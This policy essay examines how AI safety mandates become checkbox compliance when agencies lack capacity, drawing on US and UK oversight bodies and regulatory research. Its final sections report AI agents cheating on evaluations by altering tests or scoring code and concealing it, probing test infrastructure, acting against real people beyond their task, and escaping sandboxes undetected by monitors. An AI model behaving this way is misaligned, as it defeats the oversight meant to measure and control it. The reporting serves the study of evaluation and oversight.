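# When AI safety mandates outrun agency capacity: how oversight becomes checkbox compliance

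## What a safety mandate asks for and who has to check it

A safety mandate for artificial intelligence (AI) is a binding requirement to assess, test or monitor an AI system by a certain date. It may appear in a law, an executive order or a government memo. Governments issue such mandates for the software their own departments use and, in some places, for the models that private companies build and sell. Each mandate requires someone to examine the system and someone else to check that the examination took place and was adequate. Both jobs require people who understand the system, and public agencies often have few of them.

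An agency in that position can still meet its deadline, because the deadline is usually for a document, such as a plan, an assessment or an entry in a list. The worry is that the document then replaces the examination. This could happen because the agency lacked the means to do more, or because its leaders preferred not to look, in which case hiring more engineers would change little. Distinguishing these explanations requires clearly defined terms.

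*Agency capacity* means the skilled staff, money, time, computing power, access and legal authority that an agency has for its duties. Skilled staff are not enough on their own, because even excellent engineers cannot test a model if its owner refuses them access. Taylor, who set up the US government's model-testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. Taylor calls this gap "verification asymmetry".

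*Checkbox compliance* means meeting a requirement by producing the required document or entry without doing the examination it should record. *Substantive scrutiny* means examining the system itself, by testing it, checking its developer's evidence or watching it in use, with the power to act on the result. An agency doesn't need its own laboratory for this, since a careful check of someone else's evidence counts. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart because a thorough test and no test at all can both produce the same record, such as a box marked "yes".

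### From the order to the audit

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells federal agencies how to manage their own use of AI. The Biden and Trump administrations each issued an OMB memo that makes a set of minimum practices a condition of using AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. One of the minimum practices is testing "high-impact" AI before use. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to services.

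Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a tool that flags claims as possibly fraudulent. OMB lists fraud detection in government services as high-impact unless an official argues otherwise in writing, so the agency has to test the tool first, in a way that reflects real use. If the vendor won't share its code and model, as may well happen, OMB requires the agency to test another way, either by querying the service and observing the outputs or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. An agency with a capable analyst could run a few thousand old claims whose true status it already knows through the tool and count how many honest claimants it flags, while an agency that sends its data to the vendor has to trust the vendor's count.

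The agency then writes an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool looks for gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who signs to accept the risk. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, and no waiver or pilot exemption covers it, the agency must stop using the AI function.

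OMB can ask for evidence of all this, but agencies routinely report much less. Each agency, with exceptions for defence and intelligence, publishes an AI use case inventory every year. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), a high-impact use in full deployment has nine fields on risk management, seven of them multiple choice. The one on testing reads: "Has pre-deployment testing been conducted for this AI use case?" Another part of the form has space to describe the data behind the model, including any evaluation data, but the form has no field for test results or a link to a test report. OMB promises to review the submissions with agencies "in line with OMB's required data fields", which means checking the form. Agencies listed 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, according to Government Executive (2026).

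Two kinds of auditor may then read the record. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. An inspector general is the independent auditor inside a federal department and reports to its head and to Congress. In a 2023 review of 23 civilian agencies, GAO compared their inventories with the federal instructions for compiling one and interviewed officials. In a later review of the Internal Revenue Service, GAO assessed the quality of the information in the agency's inventory.

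An auditor who compares an entry with the instructions can tell whether the entry is complete, but not whether the fraud tool flags honest people. To find that out, the auditor has to get the test file, if it exists, or run a new test. In August 2026 the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explained to agencies how the legal definition of a federal record applies to AI inputs, outputs, data and audit trails. If an agency keeps its test outputs, an auditor can recalculate the results three years later; otherwise the only record of the test is the "yes" in the entry.

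### Three kinds of oversight

The fraud tool is an example of **government checking its own AI**. The checker and the user belong to the same government, so access and authority should be easy to arrange. Independence is the weak point, because the agency that wants the tool also assesses it. In the United States, OMB issues the orders, agencies carry them out, and GAO and the inspectors general audit. In the United Kingdom, central departments publish records of their algorithmic tools under a national transparency standard, and the National Audit Office audits departments for Parliament. The European Union's general AI law, the AI Act, binds public bodies as well as companies. National authorities supervise public bodies in the member states, and the European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions.

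**Government testing of developers' models** covers systems that the government does not own and may never use. The US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models works with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. The centre has changed its name more than once and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Its place in government is a little unsettled, as the White House recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices as well, according to PBS News' *AP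 sources* (2026).

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has several agencies build a classified benchmark for testing cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, but they can decline because the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this could leave gaps if major developers don't take part, the criteria for covered models are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

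Britain's counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023. It had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It too depends on developers' cooperation. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models and demand information for those evaluations.

That power to demand belongs to the remaining kind of oversight, **government enforcing duties on private firms**. A regulator can penalise a firm that fails to do what the law requires. The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other AI systems that the Act covers. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, so existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and financial services, apply the laws they already have. The Congressional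 Research Service says US federal policy also relies largely on agencies' existing powers and on voluntary testing, although bills before Congress would require some developers to test before release. Not all of it is voluntary, since the Service also notes that the administration required Anthropic, a leading developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### A form and an evaluation of the same model

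GLM-5.2 is a large language model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) open for anyone to download. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a model card for it, a standard form describing the model and how it was built. The card's entries for the size, collection, labelling and properties of the training data all read "Undisclosed", as do those for the collection, labelling and properties of the testing data. The card also lists benchmarks, reports state-of-the-art results on them, and includes a general passage on how essential testing is before deployment. This is a distributor's card, not a government filing, and "Undisclosed" is an honest answer. But a reader who checked only that every field had an entry would pass it.

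CAISSI, then still called CAISI, evaluated the same model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in a 21-page report that compared the developer's claims with the centre's own results (CAISI, 2026). Z.ai had called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. The centre judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but behind the leading US models and roughly level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The centre also tested how well the model resisted attacks. According to NIST's summary (2026), GLM-5.2 seemed potentially harder to hijack or "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring its safeguards) than other Chinese open-weight models, but anyone who hosts the model can still get around its safeguards.

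| | Model card (NVIDIA) | Evaluation (CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The developer's published documents | The model itself: a download here, the developer's consent for a closed model |
| Skills | Reading technical documents and filling in a template | Engineers to run the model, specialists to set and judge the tasks, someone with sound statistics |
| Computing power | An office computer | Several data-centre chips at once, and more for every extra run |
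| Time | Probably hours | About a month from the model's release to the published result |

The computing row is based on the model's size. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, a separate test by the security firm Irregular, which hosted the model itself, reports that the model has 750 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone take up 750 gigabytes of memory, more than a single chip can hold.

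The agency's need for statistical expertise is easier to overlook. NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, the share expected across the wider population of similar questions. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right has a benchmark accuracy of 80 percent. If those questions are a random draw from a much larger pool, its generalized accuracy could plausibly be from about 72 to 88 percent. NIST gives no single formula for all cases and leaves the choice of method to the evaluator, so the agency needs an evaluator who knows enough statistics to choose one.

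Tests of what a model can do when it acts on its own cost even more. The AI Security Institute uses "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model works through many steps to reach, say, protected data. Just to compare an existing range with a new one, its staff ran seven models 122 times on isolated machines. Budget also affects the results. For one set of cyber tests, the institute caps each model at 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text), and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the cap limits the models' success. The institute has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", in a briefing summarised in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agency with too little computing power can therefore run a real test in good faith and come away falsely reassured, which is a failure of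 capacity rather than checkbox compliance.

### What separates a useful record from an empty one

Paperwork can be useful. The evaluation of GLM-5.2 is a document too, and without the benefits agency's file, nobody could later work out why the agency approved the fraud tool. A record is worth having when it reports a result that someone could check and when a bad result changes a decision.

"Testing conducted: yes" records that a test took place but not what it found. A statement such as "The tool wrongly flagged 60 of 1,000 valid claims" would give readers a result they could dispute. By that standard, the federal inventory's testing field is weak even when an agency fills it in honestly, though the impact assessment behind it may be much better.

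Checking a result takes the method, the data and some form of access to the system. Any sufficiently equipped laboratory can repeat a test on a model with open weights, but the NSA's classified benchmark is harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that no qualified outsider is in a position to catch an error. There is a real justification for keeping the cyber tests secret, because a public list could help attackers or let developers train models to pass them. The case for secrecy seems weaker for the voluntary framework for access, which the White House finalised in August 2026 and had still not published when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

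Whether a bad result would change anything is the hardest of these to judge from outside, because most records on file report good results. It helps if someone has fixed the consequence in advance. OMB's rule that an agency must stop a non-compliant use does this, at least in writing, though it would be stronger if the agency also had to name beforehand the error rate that counts as failure. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 does well on the other two counts and poorly on this one. The weights were already public when the evaluation came out, and none of the tasks NIST lists for the centre would let it block or recall a model, though buyers and other agencies may act on the findings. The centre had the engineers, computing power and access, but it lacked authority, which is also part of capacity and can't be gained by hiring.

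## How a short-staffed agency comes to check documents instead of systems

Other agencies have the reverse of CAISI's problem, with legal authority over a system but nobody free to examine it. Legislators and executives tend to add duties, usually one at a time and each for a decent reason, while the agency's staff stays about the same size. To check whether the agency is keeping up, its superiors (a department head, a budget office, a committee of Congress) can count the filings that arrive on time. They can't easily judge whether a test was any good, because that takes the same expertise the agency is short of. The agency therefore gets into trouble for late filings but usually not for shallow tests, so its staff tend to shift their time towards filings.

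This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. But the explanation depends on every step being true, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

### Forty systems and twelve engineers

Part of the effect is arithmetic, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agency oversees 40 AI systems and has 12 engineers who each work 1,500 hours a year, or 18,000 hours in all. Each system needs an 8-hour document check, in which an engineer reads the file to confirm that all the required parts are there. Testing the system itself takes 1,200 hours. Then the legislature and the budget office give the agency 17 reporting tasks of 600 hours each.

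| Invented example | Before the reporting tasks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hours available | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Document checks (40 × 8 hours) | 320 | 320 |
| Reporting (17 × 600 hours) | 0 | 10,200 |
| Hours left for testing | 17,680 | 7,480 |
| Systems tested (1,200 hours each) | 14 | 6 |
| Complete files | 40 | 40 |

With 14 tests a year, the agency tests each system about once every three years. With six, it takes almost seven years to reach each system, and the vendor may well have replaced it by then. The bottom row doesn't change, so a superior who counts complete files will see no difference between the two years.

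The reporting tasks crowd out the tests and worsen an existing shortage, which left 26 systems untested even before those tasks were added. The document checks have little effect, since dropping all forty would free 320 hours, about a quarter of the time one test takes. The agency would need just over 39 engineers to test every system and file every report. The same problem has been measured at NIST's database of software vulnerabilities, where reports came in faster than staff could analyse them.

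The arithmetic doesn't determine which work the agency cuts, though. The agency could keep its 14 tests and file only one of the 17 reports, but hardly any agencies would do that, given their incentives.

### Why the reports win

Economists call the person who assigns work the principal and the person who does it the agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what the principal should reward when the agent has several tasks and only some of them can be measured. They start from the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents of the idea feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. (A footnote mentions a teacher in South Carolina who went further and gave pupils the answers.)

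In the simplest version of the model the agent divides effort between two tasks. Let task 1 be paperwork and task 2 be testing. The principal sees a measure of the paperwork, with some error, and sees nothing of the testing. The agent gets a fixed wage plus a reward, *a*, for each unit of measured paperwork. If the best arrangement has the agent doing some of both, the reward that leaves the two sides best off together is:

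a = (B1 − B2 × C12 / C22) / (1 + r × s² × (C11 − C12² / C22))

- B1 and B2 are what one more unit of paperwork, or of testing, is worth to the principal.
- C11 and C22 measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome to the agent as the agent does more of it.
- C12 measures how much extra paperwork adds to the burden of testing.
- r is the agent's dislike of risk, and s² is the variance of the error in measuring paperwork.

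Most of the argument is in the top line, where the ratio C12/C22 is the amount of testing that each extra unit of paperwork displaces. Nobody rewards the testing, so the agent does it willingly only until more of it would become a burden. Extra paperwork brings that point closer, so the agent tests less. The top line is therefore the value of the extra paperwork minus the value of the testing it displaces.

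In an invented example, a unit of paperwork is worth 1, a unit of testing is worth 3, and each extra unit of paperwork displaces half a unit of testing. The net value of an extra unit of paperwork is then 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the principal would do best to discourage it. But staff can always file less without making themselves worse off, so a negative reward for paperwork makes little practical sense and the best available reward is zero.

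A noisy measure makes the agent's pay depend partly on chance, which is a reason for a smaller reward. Filings have almost no noise, because a report either arrived or didn't. Such a precise measure would justify a strong reward if the agent had only one task, but with two, the precision doesn't help because the problem is what the measure leaves out.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work through an extreme case in which a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how much care the builder takes, and the job is worthless without care. Any bonus for speed then draws all of the builder's attention to speed, so the best contract is a fixed payment. A file on an untested system is close to this case, though it may be worth a little more than nothing.

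Civil servants have fixed salaries, but pay is only one of their incentives. If the model were only about pay, it would predict that an agency's engineers divide their time as their managers ask. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes a move away from models "narrowly focused on pay for performance" towards ones in which firms make wide use of non-financial instruments. For an agency, these might include an awkward hearing, a red mark on a budget office's chart, or damage to a director's reputation for delivering. If a missed report brings any of these and a skipped test doesn't, the agency's managers face the equivalent of the bonus for speed even though their engineers don't, and they set the engineers' priorities accordingly. This extends the theory by analogy, and the 1991 paper doesn't test it on agencies.

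The model also suggests a partial remedy. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, so that they don't compete for the same person's attention. In the invented agency, seven engineers would have almost exactly enough time for all the paperwork while five only tested. Those five have 7,500 hours, enough for six tests. The split would keep reports that overrun from taking time away from the six tests, but it wouldn't free enough time for a seventh.

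The model assumes that the second task can't be measured, which is too strong for AI, because a superior can pay someone competent to repeat a test. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains historically why American overseers seldom do. Courts and Congress set up expert agencies for problems they couldn't master themselves, beginning with the railways in 1887, and then had to supervise experts whose work they couldn't follow. They therefore required records, stated reasons and disclosure, which generalists could check without redoing the work. Caputo calls these "procedural proxies for substantive review". During deliberations over *Chevron*, a 1984 case about an air-pollution rule, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted to siding with the agency when the technical argument became too confusing.

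These proxies also take up staff time. Caputo cites a recent revision of the US limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years to change one number. Officials had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, though the statute requires only a "concise general statement". Some of those comments presumably improved the rule, but a supervisor who can't judge the substance will tend to ask for more documents, often written by people who could have been doing the analysis.

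### What overloaded regulators drop

Political scientists have measured how mandates outgrow agency capacity in older fields of regulation. In 2019, Adam, Hurka, Knill and Steinebach used the term "policy accumulation" for governments' tendency to adopt more policies than they abolish. Knill, Steinebach and Zink (2025), in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on overloaded agencies, report that the average stock of environmental policies in six European countries grew by 662 percent between 1976 and 2020. Social policies, an older field, grew by 28.3 percent. Over the same decades, the staff and money to implement these policies stagnated at best, and in many cases shrank.

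The 662 percent figure needs some care, partly because environmental policy started from a low base. The research group also counts each pairing of a target with an instrument, such as a ban on a particular emission, as one policy, though some bans take far more work to enforce than others. The direction is still hard to dispute, and it makes political sense because politicians can announce a new policy, while voters rarely notice who hired the inspectors.

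Knill and colleagues call the result "policy triage", meaning that an overloaded agency neglects some duties to perform others. Zink, Knill and Steinebach (2024), in *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage*, looked for it in 16 national agencies for environmental and social policy in Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom. They drew on 140 interviews, 41 with agency staff and the rest with outsiders who could confirm or dispute the staff's accounts. They rated how often each agency made such trade-offs and how serious the neglect was. In serious cases, agencies abandon on-the-spot inspections or "rubber-stamp" permits and benefits they should examine.

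Seven agencies showed little triage, five a moderate amount and four a great deal. The last group included Italy's environmental research institute and England's Environment Agency. At the Italian institute, one interviewee estimated that about 40 percent of tasks went undone, and another said that staff no longer carried out specific investigations and only compared readings with the legal limits. At the Environment Agency, triage had become official strategy. A leaked briefing told staff to spend less effort on low-risk incidents, and an officer told a reporter that nobody would visit a site "unless there were dead fish floating everywhere".

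In most of the seven agencies that escaped, staffing had roughly kept pace with the work, which fits the idea that capacity matters. Zink and colleagues credit three conditions: politicians couldn't easily blame the agency for failures, the agency could obtain more resources when it needed them, and its staff were committed to making up the shortfall. All seven agencies scored high on all three. That match is suspiciously neat, and the study was exploratory, so the three conditions are better treated as a hypothesis than a finding. Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues make a related argument in *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, that the gap between policies and capacity depends on how closely the officials who design policies are tied to those who carry them out. Denmark's environmental agency, for example, has procedures that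 make policymakers assess whether a new rule is feasible before they adopt it.

If politicians can blame an agency for failing at a job they never funded, they have little reason to fund it. The shortage of engineers is real, but it is also the result of someone's choice, which complicates any attempt to decide whether the agency lacked the means or its leaders preferred not to look.

Interviews can't show that a new duty caused an old one to suffer. The best evidence of that comes from American air pollution control. In 1990 Congress created the Acid Rain Program to cut emissions from power plants. It began in 1995 with the largest and dirtiest plants, which were in six of the ten regions of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The other four regions didn't have to take it on until 2000. *Bureaucratic Overload and Policy Triage* (Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach, 2024) treats this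 five-year gap as a natural experiment. It follows 4,338 industrial sites from 1990 to 2001, leaves out inspections that served only the new programme, and compares the change in the chance of an EPA inspection between the six early regions and the other four. Comparing changes instead of levels removes any lasting difference between the regions. Staff numbers moved in much the same way in both groups, so the early regions took on more work without gaining staff relative to the others.

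By the third year, the chance of an inspection in the early regions had fallen by about 22.6 percent relative to the other regions. Kaplaner and colleagues describe this as one plant in five no longer getting its usual inspection. State and local inspectors didn't fill the gap. The difference disappeared once the remaining regions had to run the programme too. The drop was mostly in site visits. Off-site reviews, in which EPA staff request a plant's data and read it at their desks, rose slightly, but far too little to compensate.

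This is about as close as anyone has come to observing an agency shift its effort from the thing it regulates to the documents about it. However, the second-year result could disappear if the early regions drifted away from the others after 1995 by as much as they ever had before, though the third-year result would survive. The inspection records also can't show what the missing visits would have found, and an agency that skips its cleanest plants loses little. The journal version, *Administrative overload and policy triage* (Kaplaner, Knill and Steinebach, 2025), reports the same fall in inspections and adds 28 interviews in Germany, Italy and Portugal, where officials described similar choices. One Italian official, quoted in the earlier draft, said, "Priority is a thing of the hierarchy." Requests from the European Union came first, then the ministry's, then the provinces', and everything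 else waited until "there is time". This is roughly what the multitask model would predict, since officials put the work requested by those above them first.

England's Environment Agency is a real case similar to the forty complete files. The Office for Environmental Protection's *A Review of Environment Agency Inspections in the Waste Operations and Installations* (2026) covers the agency's inspections of waste sites between 2018 and 2022. The agency aims for 97 percent of sites to comply with their permits, and it had reported meeting that target for over a decade. But 29 percent of sites had no inspection in 2022, and the agency's system automatically put them in the top compliance band. Without those sites, the agency's own traffic-light scale would have shown amber instead of green. The Office for Environmental Protection thinks the agency can be confident about only about 64 percent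 of sites. Nobody had enough evidence to know whether the rest were following the rules.

The agency did 42 percent of its completed inspections remotely. Among the remote checks of well-rated sites that the reviewers examined, 57 percent gave little assurance that the site was performing well. The reviewers also judged 26 percent of on-site inspections at top-rated sites too shallow to be of much use. Shallow checks can worsen the shortage, because operators pay an annual fee that depends partly on their record. When an inspector misses a breach, the agency may collect less the following year.

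Short staffing seems to explain only part of this. Inspectors averaged about two inspections a month, one on site and one remote, and other duties took up a substantial part of their time. The agency had also let its formal quality checks on inspections lapse. That may have been triage too, but a manager could have kept checking a small sample with modest effort, so it's hard to blame the lapse on workload alone. The agency has since changed how it regulates these sites, and the review's data are too old to show whether the changes worked.

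### Compliance without a shortage

Workload alone can't explain empty paperwork, because some well-staffed organisations produce it too. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but was vague about how to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, often on the advice of personnel professionals who had an interest in promoting them. Judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, even where hiring and promotion had hardly changed. This is *symbolic compliance*, in which an organisation adopts structures and documents that signal obedience without changing its practice. A grievance office can still help people, but its existence doesn't show that it does.

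Edelman's account depends on a vague law and a judge or regulator who accepts the structure as proof of compliance. The complying organisation doesn't have to be short-staffed, and a corporation with hundreds of lawyers can build such a structure very well. A shortage at the overseer may still matter, because an overseer without the time or skill to examine practice has little to go on except the structure.

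Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, reached a similar point from the auditor's side in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of the rest of British public life. Auditors can't observe everything a hospital does, so they examine its systems for checking itself, which Power called the "control of control". The hospital learns to produce what auditors can examine. It may set up a small office to satisfy the auditors while the doctors carry on as before, or the audit's demands may gradually reshape the doctors' work.

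Power's book interprets a trend but doesn't measure it, and nobody knows what British auditors would have found if they had looked at the wards instead.

For AI, the fullest evidence on symbolic compliance comes from companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of responsible AI practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give responsible AI work too little priority compared with building and shipping products. Teams are short-staffed and often have to fit evaluations into a product team's schedule, which leaves time only for a surface check. Practitioners in several studies feared that a lack of resources was turning their work into a "check-the-box" exercise. In finance, hiring and healthcare, where the law already requires fair treatment, companies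 often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it.

A test record can be meaningless if the person who ran the test lacked the necessary skill. In a 2023 study from the review, many practitioners applied every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked among the results to justify the model. The file would still show a long list of completed tests.

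Most of the review's 161 studies rely on interviews, so they record what practitioners say about their work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review also excluded studies that covered only the public sector. It shows that superficial checks in companies are associated with shortages of time and skill, which makes the same pattern plausible in agencies but doesn't establish it.

### When a required plan changes behaviour

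Regulators can have good reasons to require documents. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studies rules that make firms analyse their own risks and plan how to control them. Such rules suit situations where firms differ too much for a regulator to prescribe the same equipment to all of them, and where harm is too hard to measure for it to enforce a limit. A food processor, for instance, has to work out where contamination could enter its production line, set up checks at those points and keep records of them. The processor knows the line better than a visiting inspector does, and writing the plan may reveal a hazard that nobody had noticed.

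AI systems fit both conditions fairly well. An official who has to describe the data behind a fraud tool may discover that it contains almost no claims from people over 80, and fix that before anyone else reads the file. But results are hard to measure, which makes a planning rule attractive and also makes an empty plan hard to detect. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators have to step in at several stages of production and that "good management" is itself ambiguous. They don't present planning rules as a cheap substitute for inspection.

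Planning rules have had some measured success. Lori Bennear's 2007 study of American manufacturing plants found that toxic releases fell further where state law required plants to plan for pollution prevention, although the effect faded after about six years. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can yield positive results, but probably not large or reliable enough ones to be the mainstay of environmental protection. In a related chapter in *Management-Based Strategies*, Coglianese and Nash (2006) compare them to the planning that the National Environmental Policy Act requires of government agencies, so the idea isn't confined to private firms.

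Deng and colleagues find something similar inside AI companies. Staff use existing and expected regulation to persuade their managers to pay for responsible-AI work, and companies expecting scrutiny have created roles and budgets before any regulator arrived. At some companies, good documentation of continuing model evaluation now counts towards an employee's performance targets, which the studies report keeps people at a tedious job. Counting can apparently help when what is counted is close to the evaluation itself.

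Much then depends on whether anyone might check the plan against the system. When the US Department of Agriculture required hazard plans from meat and poultry plants in 1996, it also set salmonella standards and tested for the bacteria, so a plant with a well-written plan could still fail if its chicken was contaminated. The invented agency's engineers could similarly spend 100 hours on each of the forty systems, asking for the owner's test data and rerunning a small part of the test. That would take 4,000 of their 7,480 hours and leave enough for two full tests instead of six. Choosing those two systems at random would keep owners from predicting which ones will be fully tested. Whether the brief checks are worth giving up four full tests depends on how often they catch a bad system, which the agency could learn by giving a few systems both.

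## Too few people who can test a model: the US and UK testing institutes

The engineers in the invented agency tested systems only when they had time left after writing reports. CAISSI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain exist to test models, so paperwork is less likely to displace testing. A shortage of testers there should instead lead to fewer tests, shallower tests or findings that arrive too late to matter. The two bodies are useful to compare because they do similar work and neither can compel a developer to do anything, but their budgets are very different.

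### Why each new model takes more work

A program can mark a simple benchmark against an answer key. Testing an *agent*, a model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser, means giving it a task, for example breaking into a simulated network. Someone has to build the network, check that the task is possible and write a scoring program that detects success.

An AI agent that can run code can also cheat on its tests. Hamin and Edelman explain in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on the US centre's research blog, that a test measures what it should only if its tasks and scoring are hard for the model to game. They add that researchers at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had already seen models raise their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. In response, the centre built an AI tool that searches transcripts of what each model did in its past tests for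 signs of cheating.

Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and the transcripts show that it looked up the answer online in 15 of them. It solved the other 45 without looking up the answer, but the evaluator can't tell how many of the 15 it could have solved that way. Its true score is somewhere between 45 and 60, and to find it, someone has to block access to the answers and run those 15 tasks again.

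Cheating seems to be common. In a July 2026 report quoted by CyberScoop, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote of five OpenAI and Anthropic models that "every model we have tested for this behavior attempted to cheat." The models didn't reliably report the cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. To find it, the institute built an automated monitor, revised it several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against examples staff had found by hand. It still treats its counts as lower bounds. In one case, staff had misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it. The model being tested wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert.

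In August the institute reported a worse incident, in which agents in a cyber test had taken sustained action against real people, outside the scope of their task. Staff had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, several of its teams tightened the internet controls, set up live monitoring and reassessed how they design tests. Most testing could not resume until around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff can't easily skip this kind of work, and they aren't testing models while they do it.

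Evaluators are also losing some of their evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's *monitorability* as how well someone can tell from its actions, outputs and other traces what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* had drawn on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could degrade. By December the institute had measurements, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

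One of those properties is that models write out their reasoning, which an evaluator can read. The institute measured how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

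In another experiment, the institute told models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes runs in which the model refused, which were 64 percent of its total. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, about 16 of every 100 runs ended in an undetected escape. 凤凰网科技 also notes that the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The newest model in the experiment, code-named DERWENT, scored 32 percent, so the rate has not risen with every new model.

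An evaluator who can't rely on a model's written reasoning has to work out what happened from its actions, which probably takes more runs and more reading. Better safety features are good for the public, but they also add to testers' work. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

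A team that stays the same size will probably test fewer models each year, or test each one less thoroughly. However, none of these findings measures staff hours, and AI tools now do some of the extra reading.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US centre as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 it became CAISSI. The centre kept testing models, although it was expected to shift from safety to speeding up AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

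The centre has many tasks for a small office. Besides testing models for dangerous capabilities, NIST has it write guidelines, compare American and foreign systems, track how widely other countries' models spread, look for backdoors in them, and coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. It also represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Under a separate agreement, it must also help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement.

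The centre has reasonably good access on paper. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reports that the agreements allow tests before and after a model's release. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis by Transformer, reports that the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website later in May without explanation. Transformer's sources said that testing continued.

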